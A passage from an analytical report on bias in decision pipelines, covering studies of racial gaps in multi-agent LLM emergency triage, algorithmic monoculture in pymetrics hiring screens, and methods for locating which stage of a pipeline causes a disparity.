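| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

Race changed a minority of answers, and about 80% of those changes gave the Black version more urgent care. The final decisions differed in the same direction in all 20 combinations. Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent care than White ones in nearly every combination.

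The average gaps are small, but they could still matter in a crowded department. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, five patients in 100 move by one level. In the invented queue with two priority classes and a load of 0.9, a difference of five percentage points in the share of patients given high priority would change the average wait by about 22 minutes.

Discussion made little difference to the average gap across the 20 combinations, which was 0.044 in both the first answers and the final decisions. The gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Wang and colleagues note that every model had at least one pattern in which the gap did not shrink, and that the pattern with the largest gap varied by model.

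However, the study is too small to support conclusions about particular communication patterns. The agents gave their first answers before reading one another's, so the pattern could not have affected those answers. Even so, the gap in Mistral's first answers was 0.022 in the ring runs and 0.086 in the chain runs. That difference arose by chance, yet it is larger than any change between first answers and final decisions in the study. The consistent direction of the gap is much stronger evidence. The final gap favoured the Black version in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three. But every run used the same 120 cases, so these aren't 60 independent confirmations.

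In a team with one agent from each of the five models, the gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017, and the team had the lowest error of any in the study. This result comes from only three runs with one pattern, and all three still favoured the Black version.

#### Why agreement doesn't remove a shared bias

If one of five agents misreads a blood pressure, the other four can outvote it, so a vote works well against independent mistakes but badly against a tendency that all the agents share. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of choosing level 2 for the Black version of a borderline case and a 40% chance for the White version. If they choose independently and the majority wins, the chances become 68.3% and 31.7%, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to about 37. With chances of 20% and 10%, the same vote would give 5.8% and 0.9%, a narrower gap in the same direction.

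In one of the study's cases, discussion widened a racial difference in the agents' ratings. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure and had once had a sudden cardiac arrest. The text gave no temperature, pulse or blood pressure. All five Qwen3 agents rated the White version level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After reading the other agents' answers, those two switched to level 2, making the team's final decision unanimous. Someone who read only one version would see a reasonable, unanimous decision.

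### Why equal accuracy hid the gap

Wang and colleagues also compared the teams' decisions with the levels in the hospital's records, which were available for 60 of the cases. The average error ranged from 0.71 to 1.01 levels, but in every combination it differed by less than 0.05 between the Black and White versions. An auditor who compared only accuracy between the two groups would have found almost no disparity.

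Suppose a model rates the urgency of 100 White patients, getting 50 right and rating the other 50 one level too low. Its average error is 0.5 levels. It then rates 100 otherwise identical Black patients in the same way, except that it places four of them one level higher, two from the group it had rated correctly and two from the group it had rated too low. This adds two errors and corrects two, so the average error is still 0.5 levels, but four Black patients go ahead of White patients with the same condition.

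The models in the study tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so some of the extra urgency they gave Black patients brought those ratings closer to the hospital's. One might therefore see the gap as harmless, or even as a correction for bias by human staff. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a priority.

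Wang and colleagues reply that care should depend on the patient's needs, and that extra urgency for one group takes staff and beds from others. Their reply is sound for a system that ranks patients against each other. A correction for past undertriage would have to identify the patients whose urgency staff underestimate, and nothing in the study suggests that the race label did so. But if the recorded triage levels are biased, they can't show which group got more appropriate care.

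### Why late corrections failed

The researchers tried to remove the gap at the final step. In one version, they told the senior-doctor agent to base every decision on the clinical facts and ignore race. In another, they removed the race label from the case that this agent read. Neither version changed the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, and some gaps grew.

By then the label had already affected the five earlier decisions. If all five agents have chosen level 2 for the Black version and level 3 for the White version, the final agent can reproduce the difference by accepting their advice, even if the patient's race is hidden from it. Masking the label at this point is like removing a protected attribute from a hiring model but leaving in its proxies, which here are the other agents' answers.

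Reading the agents' explanations would not have helped either. In an extra test with Qwen3 and Mistral, the researchers asked every agent for a reason. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, but none of the 1,983 explanations from those 62 pairs mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues also added an instruction at every step that warned each agent about stereotypes and asked it to set them aside. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the average for Phi-4 rose from 0.033 to 0.078. The researchers argue that correcting individual agents can't fix a disparity that lies in how the team combines them. But the disparity was already present in the agents' first answers, so that explanation seems incomplete. The warning may have made the agents focus more on the race label, though the researchers didn't test this.

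#### What the proposed ensemble measures

Wang and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the Diverse-Perspective Ensemble, in which five agents each read a different version of the patient's case. Four versions label the patient White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respectively, and the fifth has no label. The agents discuss the case as before, and the final agent reads the unlabelled version along with their decisions.

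The researchers report that this reduced the gap by 67% to 94% in the shared pool, but that figure compares two different quantities. For an ordinary team, the gap is the difference between its final decisions on the Black and White versions of a case. The ensemble makes only one decision per patient, so the researchers measured the difference, after the last round of discussion, between the agent that read the Black version and the agent that read the White version. The reduction therefore shows how closely those two agents came to agree.

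The ensemble's final decision can't depend on the patient's own race label, even if the agents never agree, because every patient goes through the same five versions. In the chain, where no agent receives all the others' answers, the internal gap grew in three of the five models, but the final decision still didn't depend on the patient's label.

Giving all five agents the unlabelled text is a simpler remedy that works equally well against the label. It made the gap zero by construction, and in the shared pool the average error stayed within about 0.02 levels of the ordinary team's. Removing the label works if it is done before the agents' first answers, but not if it is done just before the last one.

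Proxies for race are harder to remove than explicit labels. Deleting the word "Black" leaves arrival by ambulance, insurance status and frequent visits in the record, and a hospital can't delete all of these without losing facts that may matter to treatment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ensemble could help because it can compare different versions of a patient's record. Someone would have to write versions with different proxies and decide which changes leave the patient's medical needs the same. The study did not try this.

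### Splitting the work among nine agents

The agents in Wang's teams all did the same job, but Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, divided the work into stages. In a simulated disaster, patients arrived over time and needed one of a few hospital beds. Four agents assessed how ill they were, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions. In the comparison condition, a single agent did all three tasks, including auditing its own decisions. Every agent was GPT-4o-mini.

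The patients came in pairs that had the same medical details but differed in nationality, religion, body type or a proxy such as phone brand. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the two patients had different outcomes. This happened in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) with one agent and 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with nine. Chance could easily explain the difference, though the data are also consistent with the larger team reducing the rate by up to 2.8 percentage points.

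The count probably includes some differences not caused by bias. Language models can give different answers to the same text, and the last free bed may go to whichever patient comes first. Arslan had no control group of fully identical pairs to show how often such differences arise.

#### An auditor with too many cases

Separate auditors flagged decisions more often than an agent checking itself. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions for breaking any of five rules, including the rule against discrimination. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. More flags aren't necessarily better, because some may be false alarms, and the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

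Arslan then limited the auditors to one review per step of the simulation. The results for biased pairs were as follows.

| Audit arrangement | Reviewed | Caught, if reviewed | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| One review per step, in order of arrival | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
| One review per step, riskiest first | 91.7% | 86.4% | 79.2% |

Overload reduced the number of cases the auditors saw but had little effect on how well they judged them. Arslan had expected the pressure to make their judgement worse. The problem was that cases at the end of the list got no attention, as happens with any ranked list when capacity is limited.

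Reviewing the riskiest decisions first helped without adding any reviews. The queue began with decisions that denied a bed or whose stated reason named a protected attribute. Starting with denials makes sense because the person harmed in an unequal pair is usually the one without a bed. Looking for protected attributes in the stated reasons may be less useful elsewhere, since race never appeared in the explanations for the unequal decisions in Wang's study.

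These percentages come from very few cases. The 65.6% is 21 of 32 biased pairs, and the 91.7% is 22 of 24. The increase in coverage was statistically significant, but the increase in biased pairs caught was not.

### Testing the whole team

Auditing each agent separately can't settle whether a team is fair, because fair agents can make an unfair team, just as fair stages can make an unfair pipeline. Wang and colleagues recommend running the complete system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions, which they call a cross-version audit. In this report's terms, it is an end-to-end audit made up of paired tests.

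The audit should also run the same version more than once. Otherwise, an auditor could mistake random changes like Nemotron-3-Super's for bias, or miss a small bias among them. The direction of the changes then shows whether one group does worse. In Qwen3's shared-pool runs, for example, the Black version got more urgent care in 23 of 360 pairs and the White version in six, a net difference of 17 pairs, or 0.047 levels per pair.

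The number of cases needed depends mainly on how one-sided the differences are. Suppose 8% of pairs get different levels. If 80% of those differences favour one group, an auditor would need about 250 independent cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If only 60% favour that group, the auditor would need about 2,400.

An auditor could also compare versions of a case at each round of discussion. Wang and colleagues did this for patient sex, using Qwen3 and 118 cases. With a hub, a difference in scans appeared during the first round. The answers changed in ten cases, always in favour of male patients, but the final decisions showed no disparity. Wang and colleagues present this as a hidden bias that an audit of the output would miss. However, the intermediate answers can affect care only if they are acted on, for example in a system that orders a scan as soon as one agent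 recommends it.

### Newer models and working hospitals

None of these experiments tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026. Young and Matthews tested two of the newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super, but individually. Both studies of teams used older or smaller models. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, but the results so far give no reason to assume that they would also be less biased. In the study by Aljohani and colleagues, neither size nor medical training reliably made models more stable.

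The evidence also depends heavily on one hospital. Young and Matthews, Zhang and Wang and colleagues all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, and Jarrett's team and Guerra-Adames and colleagues used them for part of their work. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker support than if each had used records from a different hospital.

There is some evidence from AI triage in use, but it concerns tools that advise nurses. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation of one such tool by Taylor and colleagues. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Unlike the agents in these experiments, a nurse can see the patient and overrule the tool. Better overall accuracy doesn't show whether similar patients got the same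 priority. A hospital could check that by running its own system on paired versions of past records and then comparing what happened to real patients. The comparison of real patients would also detect the effects of proxies that remain when the label is changed.

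## When many employers screen with one vendor's models

Employers often buy screening models from a vendor that also supplies other employers. By May 2023, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used software from one vendor, HireVue. For somebody who applies to several of a vendor's customers, the decision pipeline is the labour market, and the vendor's models are its first stage. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or similar ones.

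Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same four employers, and each employer's screen rejects half of them. The table shows how many of the four screens people pass.

| Screens passed | Four independent screens | Four identical screens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 50% |

In both columns, every employer rejects half its applicants and people pass two screens on average, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. But with independent screens, about 63 people fail all four (0.5⁴ = 6.25%), and with identical screens, 500 do. A shared screen repeats any mistake about a person at all four employers.

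Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this effect outcome homogenization and proposed that models could produce it without being identical if they share components such as training data. Several of the same researchers have since tested the idea on real hiring data.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, published in May 2026, covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Models built by pymetrics screened all of the applications.

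Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score too low to be recommended. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days.

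The researchers separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact against a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so they used a stricter standard of significance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
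|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, and six had it against Hispanic applicants.

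The figure of 25.87% is a share of Black applicants' applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. The models recommended many of the applications in that share, so it is not the share they wrongly rejected. The missing recommendations in the last row are a better measure of the loss. The 11,513 for Black applicants amount to about 7% of all their applications, and the 29,320 for Asian applicants to about 4% of theirs.

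### How averaging hid the disparity

The 0.90 impact ratio for Black applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule, comes from pooling all the positions. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published their own pooled analysis and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. A hypothetical vendor with four positions, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants, shows how both results can be right.

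| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Positions 2, 3 and 4 | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| All four pooled | 60% | 52.5% | 0.88 |

The three even positions dilute the gap at the first one, and something similar seems to have happened in the real data. The 82 positions with adverse impact had 11,513 missing recommendations, or 29 for every 100 applications they received from Black applicants. Spread over Black applicants' applications to all positions, the same shortfall is about seven per 100.

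Gaps can also cancel each other out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they found roughly this pattern. But because so few positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, dilution probably hid more of the gaps than cancellation did.

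The US Guidelines assess adverse impact one job at a time because they are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. Among the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had average impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. New York City's guidance for auditing a vendor's software includes a worked example that appears to merge data from several employers, which would hide adverse impact in the same way.

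About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and many positions had too few applicants who did, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact. They also applied the American rule to an international dataset in which London was the most common city, so an employer whose position failed the test did not necessarily break any law that applied to it.

"We don't know what is causing these disparities," another of the researchers, Dan Jurafsky, said in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model before use. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and found that they had been trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Bana guesses that the way people play acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance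 by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may treat risk differently. The models also learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be diverse. The constraint may also have held for the people in the training data but not for those who later applied, much as Amsterdam's correction to its welfare model failed on new applications.

### Rejected by every employer

The second part of the study covers people who applied to more than one position. Among the 35,712 people who made four applications, 10% received no recommendation from pymetrics' models. Among the 522 who made ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received none.

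Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance even if the decisions were independent, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen. For each person, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions the person applied to. Someone who applied to positions rejecting 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants would have a 3.6% chance of being rejected by all four. The researchers averaged these chances over everyone who made the same number of applications to get a baseline. The observed rate of rejection everywhere was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications studied. As a rough guide, four independent screens that each rejected 41.8% of applicants would reject 3% of people everywhere.

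Employers' use of identical models explains little of the excess. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models scored the same stored gameplay.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed a 2022 study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Callbacks were much rarer there than pymetrics' recommendations. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with the 33.3% expected if companies decided independently. Across the whole dataset, the results were consistent with independent decisions. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

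That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally attractive to each employer, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Four unrelated employers who all judged ability well would tend to reject the same weak applicants, so the rate would exceed the baseline even without a shared vendor. Real applicants also stop applying once they find a job, so those who apply ten times may include more people whom most employers reject. The study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

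A simulation avoids the problem of people who stop applying. The researchers sampled 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which produced results for 939 applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of these people. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers then drew positions at random from those each person might plausibly have tried, judging by where people with overlapping application histories had applied. The share of people rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% after 25 applications each, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

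A shared tool doesn't always give the same applicant the same result. The pymetrics models return the same score for the same gameplay, but Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reports that, in tests of two recruitment platforms, the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. With an inconsistent tool, fewer people might be rejected by every employer, but only because its decisions depend partly on chance.

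### What the employers and the vendor did

All of these figures describe recommendations. The data don't show whom the 156 employers interviewed or hired, or how closely their recruiters followed the models. Some clients saw the results in three colour-coded bands or five tiers instead of a yes or no. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. That assumption is reasonable for a busy employer, but later stages could have widened or narrowed the racial gaps.

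The vendor does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment. At the time of the purchase, Harver called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". However, pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and agreed to have no veto over the results. Few vendors have allowed anything comparable, so it's unknown whether their models would do better or worse.

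### Is a shared model wrong in itself?

A biased model is a problem even if only one employer uses it, but it is harder to say whether sharing the model among many employers does additional harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing does less additional harm than critics suppose. Their answer depends on whether the harm is to individuals, to groups or to the quality of hiring.

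#### Harm to individuals

Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies of homogenization, objects to shared screening because it shuts some people out of every opportunity. She thinks those people could reasonably reject such a system if an easy alternative would exclude fewer. She favours each firm adding some randomness to its screening.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model doesn't change the number of jobs. If each of the four employers in the first example has five vacancies, they will hire 20 people whether their screens are identical or independent, and the other 980 won't get a job. With identical screens, all 20 hires come from one group of 500, while with independent screens about 937 people remain candidates for at least one job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a human reviewer is worth much to someone who doesn't then get the job.

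They also point out that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the next. If all firms use one ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second. This works in their model, where firms hire in turn from a complete ranking, but not with a fixed threshold like the one pymetrics used. A person who scores 0.45 still has that score after somebody else takes the first job, so an employer would have to lower its threshold to reach that person.

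Whether the exclusion is fair depends largely on whether the excluded people were less suitable. Hedden and Raghavan argue that fairness may not require giving everyone a chance when some candidates have a stronger claim on merit. That argument is reasonable for an accurate screen but much less convincing for one that only loosely tracks ability, because the half who lose every chance may be nearly as good as the half who keep theirs. The pymetrics study could not measure how well the models picked good workers, so it doesn't show how accurate their screening was.

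A person who learns from one rejection might do better at the next employer, unless that employer reuses the first result. Hedden and Raghavan call a system that forwards scores in this way a very strict version of monoculture, and they expect a better one to respond to new qualifications and effort. Pymetrics came fairly close to the strict version by reusing gameplay for 330 days. But Hedden and Raghavan rightly point out that when separate screens reward people for applying widely, those with more time and money can benefit most.

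#### Harm to groups

Hedden and Raghavan show that 90 different models can be more likely to exclude a whole group than one shared model is. With separate models, a person can rank second at every firm and still end up without a job, so a group can lose out without coming last anywhere. If no available model had an extreme bias against any group, a shared model would never exclude a whole group, but a combination of separate models still could. A shared model is riskier when every available model has an extreme bias against some group. It would then be certain to exclude a whole group, whereas separate models might be biased against different groups.

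The pymetrics data aren't enough to settle the question, because they include no comparable market with many vendors. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions they studied, not far from the 10.6% at pymetrics, but the two studies used different tests. Results also varied a lot among pymetrics' own models. Nearly nine in ten positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, so using one vendor did not spread a uniform bias to every employer.

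Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared model could make discrimination easier to find and correct. The study partly supports this, because one vendor's records let the researchers follow applicants across 156 employers. But the disparity had not shown up in the vendor's own pooled analysis, and the researchers could look for it only because the vendor let them.

#### Loss of hiring quality

A shared model can also lead employers to hire worse people, even if the model is more accurate than any of their own reviewers. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, two good and one unsuitable. A reviewer usually ranks both good candidates above the unsuitable one, but sometimes ranks one of the good ones last, at random.

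Suppose human reviewers make this mistake 20% of the time and an algorithm makes it 15% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm's ranking, they hire its top two, so the unsuitable candidate gets a job 15% of the time. If each firm has its own reviewer, the first firm still hires someone good. The second makes a bad hire only if its reviewer underrated the good candidate who is left, which happens 10% of the time. The less accurate reviewers do better because the second firm's reviewer ranks the candidates independently.

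In this example, the firm hiring second would do better to go back to its own reviewer. In other cases, each firm will choose the algorithm no matter what the other does, although they would hire better people in total if neither used it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that, under two conditions, however accurate the human reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

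The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice, which makes a fresh ranking valuable. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a more accurate competitor is more likely to have taken the best person. Each firm that adopts the algorithm improves its own choice but leaves worse candidates for the other, and it has no reason to consider that harm.

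In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when firms choose their sources of advice in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The result holds for any number of firms and sources. They call it reassuring, but it still allows a serious loss of up to half the value. It assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model that regularly placed stronger Black candidates below weaker White ones would violate that assumption. The guarantee then weakens as the bias grows, and disappears if the bias has no limit.

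The advantage of separate opinions depends on their independence, an assumption Hedden and Raghavan consider unrealistic. Hiring managers share prejudices, for instance against foreign accents, and different vendors may train on overlapping data. So an employer that switches vendors won't necessarily get an independent opinion.

A vendor could also combine many separate assessments into one shared score. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, those using separate estimates came close behind, and those sharing a single estimate did worst. But somebody would have to collect all those assessments, and employers buy a model in large part to avoid that work.

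Perhaps the most compelling objection, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that if every firm passes over the same candidate, no firm discovers that the candidate would have been good. This is the selective labels problem across a whole market. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms that started with separate information learned more about the candidates, and hired better ones, than firms that started with the same information. Pooling all the initial information led to even better hires. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they do.

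## Finding the stage that causes a disparity and correcting it

An organisation that finds a disparity in its final results has to work out which stage to change. It can start, with little effort, by counting how many people from each group enter and leave each stage. For example, an employer might receive 2,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, then record how many from each group remain after each stage.

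| Stage | Group A passing | Group B passing | B's rate divided by A's | Share of the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's screen | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0.90 | 21% |
| Recruiters' review | 400 of 800 (50%) | 117 of 360 (32.5%) | 0.65 | 84% |
| Interview | 160 of 400 (40%) | 45 of 117 (38.5%) | 0.96 | 8% |
| Job offer | 120 of 160 (75%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 1.07 | −13% |
| Whole pipeline | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 0.60 | 100% |

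The ratios in the fourth column are impact ratios except at the offer stage, where group B does better and the impact ratio would be 0.94. Group A stays in the denominator throughout so that the four ratios multiply to give the final ratio of 0.60. Their logarithms therefore add up to the logarithm of the final ratio, and a stage's share of the final gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by that total. The recruiters' review accounts for ln 0.65 / ln 0.60, or 84%, of the gap. The offer stage has a negative share because it narrowed the gap.

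The table can also be used to estimate the effect of equalising one stage while leaving the others unchanged. If the recruiters had passed half of group B's 360 files, as they did for group A, about 55 people from group B would have received offers, and the final ratio would have been 0.92. Equalising the model's screen would have produced 40 offers and a ratio of 0.67. Both estimates assume that the extra people would have done as well at later stages as those who actually got through.

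Chance could easily explain the differences at the last two stages, and the difference at the model's screen is only just statistically significant. Chance would almost never produce a difference as large as the one in the recruiters' decisions.

The same arithmetic works with group shares. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, 9.4% of those recruiters chose to interview and under 5% of those hired. Their selection rate was about 0.69 times everyone else's at the résumé review and at most 0.35 times over the whole process. At least about two-thirds of the gap therefore arose after the review. The shares come from slightly different periods, and the stage after the review includes candidates who turned down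 an offer.

### What the counts leave out

The table shows where people left the pipeline, but the disparity may have begun earlier. If the recruiters work down a list sorted by the model's scores and stop when they have enough candidates, much of the gap at their stage comes from the model.

The counts also don't show whether the two groups had the same qualifications. Suppose the recruiters pass every file that lists a professional certificate and no others, and 50% of group A's files list one, compared with 32.5% of group B's. The recruiters would be applying the same rule to everyone, and the employer would have to ask whether the job requires the certificate.

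The table leaves out people who never applied. Suppose 4,000 people in each group could have done the job, but half of them applied from group A and only a quarter from group B, perhaps because of where the job was advertised. The offer rates among everyone who could have done the job are then 3% and 0.9%, a ratio of 0.30. Even if the employer eliminated every gap in the table, the ratio would still be only 0.50. The employer would need outside information about the labour market to notice this.

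### Paired tests from application to interview

A paired test controls for qualifications by keeping them the same in both applications. If software runs every stage, the operator can submit two versions of a case and compare the results, as researchers did with teams of AI agents in triage. If people make some of the decisions, testers have to send invented applications and wait for replies.

A test of several stages needs more applications than a test of one, because fewer people get through. In the table, 20% of applicants in one group reach an interview, against 11.7% in the other. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the gap is that large, a tester would need about 300 applications from each group. A test of the recruiters alone, using files that had already passed the screen, would need about 120 from each. The test of several stages also has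 to end at the interview, since an invented applicant can't attend one.

A record of invitations and rejections may not show when two applications began to be treated differently. Li and colleagues cite a study by Bartoš and colleagues in which hiring managers in Eastern Europe paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. To detect that difference in attention, a tester would have to record whether anyone opened each résumé and for how long.

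A test that changes only a name or a group label cannot detect a requirement that fewer people in group B meet. In the certificate example, both versions of every application would get the same answer. Alongside the table, that result would still suggest that the gap comes from what the files contain and not from how recruiters react to a name.

### Running the pipeline with and without the score

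To separate the model's influence from the recruiters' own judgement, the employer could hide the score on a random half of the files that pass the screen. Suppose this gives the following pass rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters see the score | 50% | 32.5% | 0.65 |
| Recruiters don't see it | 48% | 45% | 0.94 |

Showing recruiters the score would then cause most of the gap that appears at their stage in the first table. Training the recruiters to avoid bias would do little, but changing or withholding the score would help.

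The experiment needs a lot of cases because it compares one gap with another. With 1,160 files divided in half, a change of this size would be statistically significant, but one half as large would not. Recruiters may also have learned from past scores which kinds of applicant the model scores highly, and hiding new scores won't undo that. Because every file in the experiment has already passed the model's screen, the results provide no information about the people it rejected.

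An organisation can sometimes learn about a stage without running an experiment. At the company Li and colleagues studied, applicants went to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been removing weaker applicants, those they passed should have done better at interview than those the other recruiters passed. They did no better, which suggests the extra rejections had little to do with quality.

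### How few triage studies measure decisions

Researchers have tested many triage models on stored records, but they have rarely measured what happened to patients with and without the model. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, screened 1,263 records and found 27 suitable studies of AI, telephone and other digital triage. Only four were similar enough to combine, and all four were of models that predict which adults in an emergency department will need critical care or deteriorate.

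Those four models had an average AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each model's AUC was between 0.065 and 0.12 higher than that of conventional triage.

A model can have a high AUC and still lead to unequal treatment once a hospital sets a threshold. Suppose a model gives everyone in group B a score ten points too low. The order of patients within each group doesn't change, so neither does each group's AUC, but a shared threshold will miss more of the seriously ill patients in group B. Ashour and colleagues give a similar warning about models whose calibration changes for one group.

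The review estimates that AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. It also estimates fewer missed cases among some ethnic minorities and patients with limited English. All these estimates are projections from assumed thresholds and rates of illness. The only randomised trial it found was of telephone triage in general practice. Of 14 studies of prediction models, the reviewers rated one at low risk of bias, seven at unclear risk and six at high risk.

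The projections for minority patients rely largely on *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), which compared triage before and after several sites introduced an AI tool. This is a weak test of how a model changes a pipeline, because it had no control group and changes in staffing or in the mix of patients could have affected the results. Ashour and colleagues judged its risk of bias to be serious. Three of the study's seven researchers also list Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a company, among their affiliations.

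The evidence is thinner still in primary care, where patients often describe their symptoms online before anyone sees them. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found four studies of tools with real patients. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, because no study of machine learning or generative AI met the criteria. Three of the studies recorded patients' age and sex, and one recorded race, but none checked whether triage was equally accurate for different social groups. Meanwhile, online consultation requests in England roughly tripled in two years, to 8.3 million in October 2025.

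A tool's advice is a poor measure of the final result. In one of the four studies, 53% of the people whom a COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have been unable to. An audit of the advice alone would count both groups as people sent to emergency care.

### Separating past disparities from those a threshold adds

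A gap in decisions based on a model's scores can come from the training data, the model itself, or the threshold applied to the scores. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) offers a way to separate these sources. In its example, a company used to hire 49% of the women and 51% of the men who applied. A model trained on those records gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means every man and no women, so the threshold widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

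They count each decision as 1 or 0 and subtract the score to get what they call the margin complement. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is always the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements. Here that is 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, so the threshold added 98 of the 100 percentage points.

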